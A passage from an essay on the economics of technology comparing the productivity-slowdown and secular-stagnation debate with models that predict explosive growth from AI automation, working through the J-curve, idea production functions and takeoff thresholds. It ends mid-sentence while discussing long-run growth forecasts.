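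The shortfall is so large that it is hard to attribute to free services. The $4.2 trillion that Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock found missing by the end of 2019 is almost $13,000 a year per American. To explain it, the value of free services that GDP misses would have to have grown by that much since 2004. Some people might value their phones that highly, but it is implausible as an average. Mismeasurement may well explain part of the slowdown, but not most of it.

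### Gains that were simply small

Robert Gordon accepted the productivity figures and concluded that computers had done less than people thought. He defended this view even during the boom of the late 1990s. Labour productivity growth in nonfarm business rose from about 1.6 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.7 percent in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two thirds of this increase to information technology, with almost half a percentage point coming from firms' use of it and another quarter of a point from greater efficiency in making computers and their chips.

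Gordon argued in 1999 that the making of computers explained the whole improvement in the trend, which would mean that their use elsewhere had added nothing. Oliner and Sichel reproduce his arithmetic with revised data. Output per hour in computer manufacturing had been growing 25.1 percent a year, and the industry made up 0.9 percent of business output. After 1995 the figures were 35.1 percent and 1.5 percent. The industry's contribution to overall productivity growth therefore rose by

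(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

Both sides agreed on this number but disagreed about how much of the remaining acceleration would last. Gordon attributed much of it to the business cycle, because firms get more out of each worker when demand is strong, and some of it to changes in how statisticians measured prices. But productivity still grew 3.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2005, even though the dot-com boom collapsed and a recession followed in 2001. Gordon later treated the revival as real but argued that it could happen only once.

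The way offices used their machines supports his view better. David, though an optimist about computers, described how the personal computer complicated a task as simple as writing a business letter. Someone had to choose a format, keep the equipment working and store copies, and this extra work could fill the time the computer saved. In the 1970s manufacturers sold machines designed only for word processing, but by the late 1980s general-purpose computers had replaced them. David thought the newer machines were more flexible but did little to improve the productivity of whole offices.

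The high returns that Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in large firms point the other way. Their estimate was imprecise (plausibly anywhere from about 40 to 120 cents a year per dollar of computers), and other studies had found poor returns. It was reasonable, on the evidence of the 1980s alone, to think that computers were either very productive but rare or not especially productive. The revival made the second view harder to defend.

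### The paradox returns

According to figures used by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, American labour productivity grew by an average of 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2016. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which they had data. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, improved very quickly during the slowdown. The best programs' error rate in a standard test of labelling photographs fell from more than 30 percent in 2010 to less than 5 percent in 2016, which was about the same as the human error rate.

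Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered whether hopes for the technology were false, whether the statistics missed its benefits, and whether a few firms captured the gains and wasted resources fighting over them. They preferred a fourth explanation, that the benefits take time to arrive, because it allows both the optimism about technology and the poor statistics to be right.

They first argued against extrapolating from recent years, which Gordon had done. In American data since 1948, labour productivity growth in one decade explained less than 1 percent of the variation in growth in the next. This is a good reason not to treat a bad decade as a forecast. But the data contain only about six pairs of decades that do not overlap, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. And if past growth does not predict future growth, it gives no reason to expect an acceleration either.

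Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then estimated how much particular technologies might raise productivity. If driverless vehicles reduced the number of drivers in American private industry from 3.5 million to 1.5 million, 120 million workers could produce what 122 million did before. Productivity would rise 1.7 percent, or 0.17 points a year over a decade. Programs that handled 60 percent of the work in call centres would add about 1 percent, or 0.1 points a year. Together, the two would close less than a fifth of the gap between annual growth of 1.3 percent and 2.8 percent. They therefore relied mainly on the argument that AI is a general purpose technology, which would lead firms in many industries to invent new products and ways of working.

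Online shopping shows how long this can take. In the late 1990s many people expected it to transform retailing, but it made up only 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was approaching 10 percent two decades later. Shops had to build new distribution networks, and customers had to change their habits. Over most of that time, warehouse stores and supercentres changed retailing more than the internet did.

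### The productivity J-curve

A delay could leave measured productivity growth unchanged until the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argued that a new general purpose technology can also lower it at first. When a firm retrains its staff, redesigns its procedures or assembles data for an AI system, it is making an investment that will be useful for years. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms build this hidden capital, and rises when the capital starts producing goods that statisticians count. A graph of the error over time looks like a J, a comparison Lawrence Summers suggested to them.

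The error in measured TFP growth is

(hidden capital's share of income × its growth rate) − (hidden investment's share of output × its growth rate)

The first term is growth that hidden capital produced but statisticians wrongly attribute to TFP. The second is growth in investment that they should count in output but don't. They underestimate TFP growth early on, when the second term is larger, and overestimate it later, when the first is larger.

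Suppose an economy has 100 hours of work a year, and each hour produces either one unit of ordinary goods or one unit of reorganisation. Each unit of reorganisation adds a quarter of a unit of ordinary goods in every later year, and nothing else changes.

| Year | Units spent on reorganisation | Counted output | Growth in counted output, percent | Output including reorganisation | Its growth, percent |
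|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | −4.0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 93 | −3.1 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 95 | 2.2 | 103 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 101 | 6.3 | 105 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 106 | 5.0 | 106 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 |

In year 2, firms put 8 hours into reorganisation and 92 into ordinary goods, and the 4 units of reorganisation from year 1 add one more unit of goods, so counted output is 93. Hours never change, so measured productivity falls 7 percent in two years and then rises 14 percent in three. The true changes in productivity are much smaller. TFP does not change at all, because the extra 6 units at the end come from the 24 units that firms invested. A statistician who cannot measure that investment will record a fall in TFP and then a rise.

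In the late 1990s Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, had reached a similar result by accounting for the disruption caused by investment in computers. He estimated that computers had been reducing growth since the mid-1970s and would add about half a percentage point a year once the boom in computer investment was over. Productivity kept growing fast after the boom ended, as his model implied, but it had already accelerated during the boom, contrary to the model.

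The J-curve is sound as accounting, but it probably explains only a small part of the slowdown after 2004. Hidden investment that stays a constant share of output lowers the level of measured productivity but not its growth. To keep growth down, that share has to keep rising. It would have had to rise by about 1.5 points every year, or roughly 18 percent of output between 2005 and 2016, to account for the whole drop in productivity growth from 2.8 to 1.3 percent, and no increase that large happened. The example its proponents give is far smaller. Companies put about $80 billion into driverless vehicles between 2014 and 2017 with almost nothing to sell, which could have lowered measured productivity growth by about 0.1 points a year.

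The dip could become important if spending on AI were much larger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that in the previous wave of computerisation, the hidden investments were about ten times as large as the spending on hardware. National accountants have since started counting software as investment, which removes part of the problem, but they still leave out most training and reorganisation.

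### A revival that fits both accounts

Both sides could cite the productivity revival of 1995–2004 as evidence. Supporters of the delay explanation could say that productivity had accelerated much as they expected, after computers had spread and firms had spent years learning to use them. Gordon could point to how soon the revival ended.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb from technologies like the electric dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity growth while workplaces were installing it. Once they all had it, output per hour stayed higher but growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo kept leading to further inventions, so it could raise growth repeatedly. Gordon in effect treats networked computers as a light bulb, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treat them as a dynamo. One burst of growth followed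 by a slowdown is consistent with both views, because growth can also slow between the bursts that a dynamo produces.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors supported the second reading by comparing American productivity since 1970 with productivity from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and combustion engines were spreading. In the earlier period growth was slow for about 25 years, fast from 1915 to 1924, slow until 1932, and then fast again, at 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. Productivity since 1970 had followed the same sequence up to the second slowdown. They presented this as a sign that a second acceleration was possible, though not guaranteed.

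### A delay without a date

They match 1995 to 1915. If the parallel had held, the second acceleration would have run from 2013 to about 2020, but growth in those years was poor.

David's comparison also gives different dates for a computer surge depending on the starting point. The surge in factory productivity came between 38 and 48 years after Edison's generating stations. The same delay after the first microprocessor, in 1971, gives 2009–2019, when there was no surge. The same delay after the commercial computers of about 1960 gives 1998–2008, which fits the revival fairly well. The history of electricity gives no basis for choosing between these starting points. David warned against inferring the timing of one technology from another, and he denied that the spread of computers had to produce a surge at all.

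This caution makes the delay argument more reasonable but also much harder to refute. Slow growth can be taken to mean that firms are still reorganising, fast growth can mean that they have finished, and a new slowdown can mean that they have started on the next technology. In its early years, a technology that will never raise productivity looks the same as one that will raise it late. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors give the example of nuclear fusion, which people have said is twenty years away for the past sixty years. Solow objected to the same weakness in 1987 in Cohen and Zysman's argument, which made everything depend on how well firms would use their machines.

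A prediction with a deadline is more useful because it can be proved wrong. In 2011 Cowen predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years. The evidence from individual firms suggests a stricter test. If the gains from investing in AI peak after about seven years, as they did with computers, firms that bought AI and reorganised early should become more productive than similar firms within that time, whatever happens to the national average. Productivity growth should also speed up first in the industries that adopted AI first.

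Some economists now argue that the J-curve has turned upward, while others think the gains are still to come. In May 2026 researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco wrote that the United States might be in the early stages of an AI productivity boom that would become clear only in retrospect (reported in Bove 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*). They may be right, since even good forecasters recognised the revival of the 1990s several years late. But an economist could have written something similar about digital technology in 2012, and growth stayed slow for several more years.

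## How did the AI takeoff models reach the opposite conclusion?

The takeoff models mostly use the same growth theory as the economists who worried about stagnation. In that theory, technology improves because researchers find new ideas, and the evidence suggests that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When people do the research, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. An economy that uses machines for research can build more of them as better technology makes it richer. Whether this produces a takeoff depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and on how much of the other work machines can do.

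### Research effort and research productivity

Many growth models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the source of Gordon's claim about the rising cost of ideas, tested this by calculating

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

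"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so higher salaries alone do not count as more research. If a constant number of researchers could sustain a constant growth rate, as many growth models assume, research productivity would stay constant.

Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 percent a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace for nearly half a century, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. (Gordon quoted a slightly lower figure.) Research productivity in the industry fell by 6.8 percent a year.

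Bloom and his co-authors compared growth in total factor productivity (TFP) across the American economy with spending on research, software and other intellectual property. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen by almost half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, and the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same pace.

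The national figures could be misleading if researchers had spread out over more products, so the study also examined narrower fields. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and it fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in the sample. But cotton research became more productive on one measure, and the productivity of some cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining.

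Outside medicine, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises output by a constant percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark. If each idea instead adds a fixed amount of output, researchers look much more productive. The same ambiguity affected the count of innovations that Cowen used. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the stagnation debate was about percentage growth rates, so they measured the right thing for that debate.

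### The idea equation

Growth theorists usually write the production of ideas as

increase in A per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ / A^(1 − φ)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The power λ measures how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and at lower values some duplicate each other's work. The power φ measures how existing technology affects the search for more. It is positive if better instruments make discoveries easier, as Mokyr argues, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas, as Cowen argued. A constant research effort produces constant growth only at φ = 1.

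With φ below 1, A^(1 − φ) rises as technology improves, which drags the growth rate down. Growth stays constant only if S^λ rises just as fast, and that requires

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of S, where r = λ / (1 − φ)

The number r is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. With λ set to 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimate that 1 − φ is 3.4 for the whole economy, so φ is −2.4 and r is 0.29. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses 0.32 for r, taken from the published version of the Bloom study, which puts φ at about −2.1. The examples below use λ = 1 and φ = −2, so r is one third.

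At these values, technology grows about 1.4 percent a year when research effort grows 4.3 percent a year, its average since the 1930s. If research effort stops rising, each doubling of technology takes eight times as long as the one before. This is the simplest form of the stagnationist case, and it holds even if ideas never run out. Bloom and his co-authors think slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the recent slowdown.

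### When machines do the research

Suppose that machines do all the research while people still make all the goods. A fixed workforce then produces output in proportion to A. If the economy spends a constant share of that output on research machines, S also rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S in the idea equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^λ / A^(1 − φ) = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

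If λ + φ is greater than 1, the last power is positive, so better technology speeds up growth, which improves technology further. The growth rate then rises without limit, and the model reaches infinite output in a finite time. If the power is ω and the present growth rate is g, this takes 1/(ωg) years, or a century when g is 2 percent and ω is 0.5. Real output can't become infinite, so some limit outside the model must slow growth before then.

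The estimate for the whole economy fails this test badly, because λ + φ is −1. Each doubling of technology takes four times as long as the one before, compared with eight times if research effort were fixed, so growth still slows. Computer chips pass easily. For Moore's Law, Bloom and his co-authors put 1 − φ at 0.2, so φ is 0.8 and λ + φ is 1.8. Someone who thinks mainly about computing will therefore find an explosion much more plausible than someone who thinks about the whole economy.

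Failing the test does not rule out a large temporary boost to growth. Suppose technology is growing 1 percent a year when machines raise research effort tenfold, once and for all. Growth jumps to 10 percent, then falls to 2.5 percent after ten years as ideas get harder to find. By then the level of technology has risen nearly 60 percent, which would have taken almost half a century at the old rate.

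### When machines do everything

The result changes completely if machines also make the goods. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines, because twice as many machines can produce twice as much without any extra people. If the economy reinvests a constant share s of its output, and machines do not wear out, then

growth rate of K = s × A

Some of the machines do research, so research effort grows as fast as the stock of machines, K. If technology, A, stayed constant, both would grow at the constant rate sA. But steady growth in research effort raises A at r times that rate, so A cannot stay constant. As A rises, so does sA, and the stock of machines grows faster. The growth rate therefore cannot settle at any level.

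This argument holds whenever r is positive, which is true for any φ below 1. A higher φ makes the explosion even easier. A very negative φ slows the acceleration but can't prevent it. Over time, technology approaches a growth rate of λ / (2 − φ) times that of the machines, which is a quarter when φ is −2. The table shows such an economy from the point where its machines are growing 10 percent a year.

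| Year | Growth of machines, percent a year | Growth of technology, percent a year | Growth of output, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 35 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model reaches infinity in year 40. So the same estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find leads to stagnation when people do the work and a takeoff when machines do all of it.

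### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, first approached the question by fitting a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson 1998) found three eras of roughly steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. World output multiplied by a few hundred in each era and grew about a hundred times faster than in the era before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. An early announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a more cautious range of one month to four years for the doubling time, with a transition within about fifty years.

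A pattern with only two transitions cannot support a precise forecast, and Hanson's forecast has already been wrong once. His median projection, which carried large uncertainty, was that the economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. World output still takes more than twenty years to double.

History alone also does not explain what would cause the next transition. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson proposed machine intelligence, and he had already built a model of its effects. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard growth model and adds computers that at first only assist people. When they become cheap enough, they replace people too. The model has exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for ordinary capital and 0.02 for computers. Population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves 1 percent a year,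 and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 percent a year. Before computers can replace people, annual growth is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 percent

Once they can, labour becomes something the economy buys at computer prices, and its exponent moves over to computers:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 percent

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own part of the capital can still grow rich. If consumers still want some services that only people can perform, enough to keep the exponent on human labour at 0.05, output doubles every 27 months.

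Hanson called his assumptions conservative because technology in this version improves at a fixed rate, regardless of what machines do. But the acceleration depends almost entirely on computers getting cheaper at the same pace indefinitely. If their price halved every four years, growth would be about 25 percent. If it stopped falling, growth would be 4.3 percent, no faster than before. This is because Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so adding more machines cannot by itself keep output growing.

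He also tried a version in which the economy learns from experience, and the effects were much larger. Lowering the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady hypothetical growth became impossible. Such a small change has this effect only because the values he chose put the economy very close to the threshold for explosive growth, so the result illustrates the mechanism well but isn't much use as a forecast.

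### Self-improving minds and signs in the data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, the institute Thiel helped fund, was interested in a machine's intelligence rather than the economy's output. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 MIRI technical report, he asked what a machine would gain by using its intelligence to improve itself, then using its improved intelligence to improve itself again. He argued that human evolution was evidence against sharply diminishing returns, because the brain had grown much larger and more capable within a few million years. He thought an intelligence explosion was likely but treated the size of the returns as an open problem.

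Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, cite Yudkowsky's report as a mathematical treatment of growth that reaches infinity in finite time. They give a simple version of the idea:

increase in intelligence per year = intelligence^(1 + ω)

Intelligence explodes if ω is greater than zero, which is the λ + φ test applied to a single mind. The evolution of the brain is weak evidence about ω, because natural selection works very differently from a machine redesigning its own software. An explosion in intelligence also need not produce one in output. As Aghion and his co-authors point out, that also depends on whether the machine can find ways to improve physical work.

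In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which he began circulating in 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that growth was about to explode. By an economic singularity he meant a point after which rapid progress in computing makes growth rise steeply. His model's results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines as machines get cheaper. If it is above 1, machines take a growing share of all spending as they get cheaper, and the economy depends less and less on the number of workers. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post by Hanson, describes a typical simulation in which the workforce is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

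The model implies six things that anyone could look for in the statistics:

- machines that substitute easily for labour
- faster productivity growth
- a rising share of income for capital
- a rising ratio of capital to output
- a rising share of information technology in the capital stock
- a growing amount of productivity that official figures miss

According to Hanson, the best estimates for four of the six had the wrong sign. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this to mean not before 2100.

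His tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because machines that nobody has built yet don't show up in the national accounts. If growth took off only when machines could do nearly everything, as in the models above, the statistics might show little sign of it beforehand.

The ratio of capital to output, one of the six tests, may fall in a takeoff rather than rise. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates the exercise every month, leaves the ratio out because better technology should eventually let each machine produce more, which would lower it. In the fully automated economy above, where output is A × K, the ratio falls as soon as A rises. The Stanford researchers follow 12 indicators and in July 2026 saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Output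 and productivity were growing at normal rates, and the two indicators with the strongest readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had long been rising.

### How much do machines have to take over?

Between an economy in which people make all the goods and one in which machines do there are many intermediate cases, and Aghion and colleagues worked out where the threshold lies. (Charles Jones, one of the three, also worked on the study of research productivity, so the same economist helped to write the best evidence for diminishing returns and the clearest account of how an explosion could get round them.)

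Suppose machines do a share a of the tasks in production and all the tasks in research, and output is

output = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

where L is a fixed number of workers. In the long run, the stock of machines rises in line with output. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent directly, which pays for more machines, which raise output again by a times as much, and so on. In total the number of machines rises by 1 / (1 − a) percent. Research effort rises by the same amount, which improves technology by a further r / (1 − a) percent. If that is more than the original 1 percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last and growth explodes.

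| Share of production tasks that machines do | Further improvement after a 1 percent rise in technology | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 percent | Growth slows |
| One third | 0.5 percent | Growth slows |
| Two thirds | 1 percent | Steady growth |
| 90 percent | 3.3 percent | Explosion |

In this model, the share of tasks that machines do equals capital's share of income, so the second row is roughly the present economy with machines replacing all its researchers. At the aggregate estimate of r, automating research would therefore not be enough for a takeoff. Machines would also have to do more than two thirds of production. If machines did only half of research tasks, r would be half as large and they would have to do more than five sixths of production.

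The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. With a lower elasticity, growth explodes only once machines do every task, because any task people still do becomes a bottleneck. Aghion and his co-authors find that gradual automation of research can still raise growth permanently in that case. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of one half, this adds 2 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort. At φ = −2, that raises annual economic growth by about 0.7 percentage points, which is enough to offset most of the slowdown after 2004 but far short of a takeoff.

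Their chapter gives conditions for a takeoff but doesn't forecast one. It also lists reasons why the conditions might fail, including limits to the search for ideas. An AI could learn far more of what humanity already knows than any person can, which would help if research had slowed because scientists need longer and longer training. But if research has slowed because there are fewer ideas left to find, an AI will run out of them too.

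### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), returned to Hanson's historical approach and reached a similar conclusion with a different model. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes this model, which covers world output since 10,000 BCE or earlier. Roodman let the growth rate depend continuously on the size of the economy, with random shocks, instead of dividing history into separate eras. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that either continuous acceleration or a sudden change of mode could explain why growth has been so much faster since the industrial revolution than before.

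In the technical paper, which he has since posted, Roodman (2026) finds that an explosion of world output is "all but inevitable", with 2047 as the median year. The model fits the past well, with most of the historical observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. His colleague Tom Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance that annual growth will reach 30 percent by 2043. Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, but he reads the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

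Growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for more than a century, which looks like a serious problem for a model of this kind, but Davidson has a good explanation. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. This loop can produce accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find. It broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children. After that, the number of researchers no longer depended on output in the same way, and growth became steady. If output could be turned into machine workers, the loop would start again.

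Davidson's explanation makes the long history relevant to AI, but it also means that Roodman's date has little value. Twelve thousand years of data, much of it guesswork, can show that growth accelerated while the loop was working, but not when machines will be good enough to restore it. Roodman acknowledges that the present slowdown might differ from earlier ones, though he notes in his Open Philanthropy essay that each of those ended in a burst of innovation.

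### The odds of explosive growth

In Coefficient Giving's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson used these arguments to estimate the probability of explosive growth, with the usual threshold of 30 percent a year. He gave three reasons to take the possibility seriously. The first was the loop between output, people and ideas. The second was that economists' own models, built to explain the steady growth of the recent past, typically predict an explosion if capital can replace labour well enough. The third did not depend on any theory. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so a forecaster should give some weight to its happening again. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

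The appeal to ignorance justifies giving a takeoff some probability above zero, but it doesn't establish how high that probability should be. Most of the case for a takeoff therefore rests on the models, and their prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that capital will replace labour.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, examined that assumption in more detail. They used Davidson's threshold but required output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent, so that a recovery from a disaster would not count. Their main argument is the loop described above. With r at 0.32 in their notation, growth explodes whenever the returns to machines in production exceed 0.68, so it can explode even if doubling the number of machines falls well short of doubling output.

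*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on a knife edge. If returns to capital are even slightly below 1, growth eventually slows, and if they are slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. That is true of a model in which technology is fixed. But when machines also do research, better technology makes up for diminishing returns in production, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.68. An economy in which machines do everything would probably be well above that threshold. The objection works better against Hanson's learning model, in which a change of one hundredth in the human share was enough to change the outcome.

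Erdil and Besiroglu also asked whether growth could explode without any new technology, just because firms could build workers. They assumed constant returns to scale, with 70 percent of income going to labour, human or digital. Under these assumptions growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of a digital worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. At a saving rate of 20 percent, a digital worker has to cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated the actual cost from the computing power of the human brain, for which a best guess is 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. In 2023 a dollar bought hardware that could perform about 2 × 10^18 operations a year, which puts the cost at almost exactly $15,000.

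So the economy in this calculation only just qualifies, and the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output to qualify. The price also excludes the robots needed for physical work. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would reduce the cost tenfold in a little over eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument, unlike Hanson's, does not require prices to keep falling after that, because constant returns allow growth to continue at a fixed price.

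Their third argument is that automating most of the economy quickly could produce explosive growth, even if the growth did not last. In one example, machines become almost unlimited in 90 percent of tasks and output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30 percent a year if this took less than about 18 years.

They then considered nine objections, including regulation and various bottlenecks, and judged none of them decisive. They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. That is a much weaker claim than Roodman's near-certainty, and it leaves open when, or whether, such an AI will exist. In forecasting 1.2 percent productivity growth to 2040, Gordon assumed that no such AI would exist by then, so both forecasts could be right.

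## Why did most economists follow the stagnation debate and not the takeoff models?

The stagnation debate had famous participants, and economists discussed it far more than the takeoff models. Many economists followed the debate without siding with the pessimists, so the attention it received doesn't show that the profession believed in stagnation.

### What economists believed in the 2010s

Around 2014, the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading American economists about a statement close to Gordon's view. The statement was that future innovations would not be transformational enough to keep income per person in the United States and western Europe growing as fast over the next century as in the past 150 years. The Kent Clark Center's *Innovation and Growth* lists the 45 responses.

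| Response | Number of economists |
|---|---|
| Agree | 3 |
| Uncertain | 22 |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 14 |
| No opinion | 6 |

Among those who took a side, opponents outnumbered supporters by almost five to one. Even the supporters were not all pessimists about technology. David Autor of MIT agreed only because he thought the last 150 years had set a "ridiculously high bar". His colleague Daron Acemoglu thought "uncertain" was the right answer, but voted "disagree" because he saw little basis for the view that ideas are running out.

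Chicago Booth's *Will Future Innovation Help Us Live Long and Prosper?* notes that the share of uncertain votes was unusually high for this panel. Six of the 22 gave their uncertainty the top confidence score of 10. One of them, Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago, called views on the question "pure speculation". Nobody suggested in the published comments that growth might become many times faster, although Oliver Hart of Harvard wrote that "anything is possible". The vote could not have revealed such a belief, because an economist who expected 2 percent growth and one who expected 30 percent would both have disagreed with the statement.

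The poll is only a rough test of support for Gordon, because his forecast covered 25 years rather than a century. The poll also did not cover Summers's claim about demand. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most leading economists thought the great inventions were over.

Official forecasters became much more pessimistic. In 2005 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts behind the federal budget, expected potential output (what the economy can produce at full employment) to grow 58 percent between 2000 and 2015, or about 3.1 percent a year. By 2015 it had lowered this figure to 38.5 percent, or about 2.2 percent a year, according to CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*.

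Economists disagreed about what caused these cuts. Brookings' *The bad news in the CBO report* attributes about half of the reduction since 2007 to trends that began before the recession, which fits Gordon's account. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, blamed the recession. In Equitable Growth's *As a Result of the Lesser Depression, 7.5% of America’s Long-Run Prosperity*, he wrote that nothing had happened on the supply side to make the long-run outlook worse.

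Even after the cuts, CBO was more optimistic than Gordon. In early 2014, CBO's *Economic Growth Is Projected to Be Solid in the Near Term* projected average GDP growth of 2.6 percent a year for 2014–2023, about 0.3 points lower than its projection a year earlier. Gordon's forecast of 0.8 percent growth per person, with the population growing a little under 1 percent, implies GDP growth of about 1.6 percent a year. CBO's projection was higher partly because it expected some recovery from the recession.

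CBO did not adopt Summers's view either. For the later years of its ten-year projections, CBO assumed that output would be about half a percent below potential, the average shortfall from 1961 to 2009. A forecaster who expected a lasting shortage of demand would have projected a larger gap. Summers could reply that weak demand also reduces potential output and so might explain some of the cuts.

The optimists were prominent too. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, argued in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age* that digital technology was only beginning to transform the economy. In 2025 the Nobel committee honoured Mokyr "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth" (quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What drives economic growth?*, 2025). Philippe Aghion, who had worked on the takeoff models, shared the prize. The award is weak evidence about opinion ten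 years earlier, but neither man was on the fringe of the profession.

### A problem that needed an answer

The best-documented reason economists paid attention to stagnation is that growth was visibly poor. The Independent traces the revival of Hansen's idea to the disappointing performance of the world economy after 2008. The economic data showed no comparable sign of a takeoff.

Interest rates near zero also made the argument about long-run growth matter for the next budget. Krugman argued that with rates at zero "virtue becomes vice and prudence is folly", because extra saving worsens the shortage of demand (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Reviewing Lawrence Summers’s et al.’s VoxEU Ebook on “Secular Stagnation”* (2014)). Governments therefore needed to know whether the shortage would pass.

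Even those who agreed that demand was weak recommended different policies. *A Reader's Guide to the Secular Stagnation Debate* (DeLong, 2015) compares three of them. Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard blamed excessive debt, which implied that governments should help clear it faster. Krugman wanted an active budget policy because the era of moderate inflation was over. Summers saw deeper problems and wanted the government to take on much more of the economy's investment and risk.

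Low rates also puzzled economists. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which funded a research programme directed by Summers and four others, says in *Secular Stagnation* that long-lasting low real rates are very difficult to fit into standard theory. Summers was still defending his thesis against Joseph Stiglitz in 2018, in SHINE's *The debate on secular stagnation goes on*.

In 2015 a takeoff model would not have helped a finance minister set the next year's budget. That probably made economists less interested in such models, but this is an inference, because the evidence shows only why they studied low interest rates.

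### Forecasts that assumed steady growth

More direct evidence comes from the way economists forecast growth over long periods. For his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson made a brief search for projections of world output to 2100. One group used statistical models of the form

growth in year t = μ + u(t)

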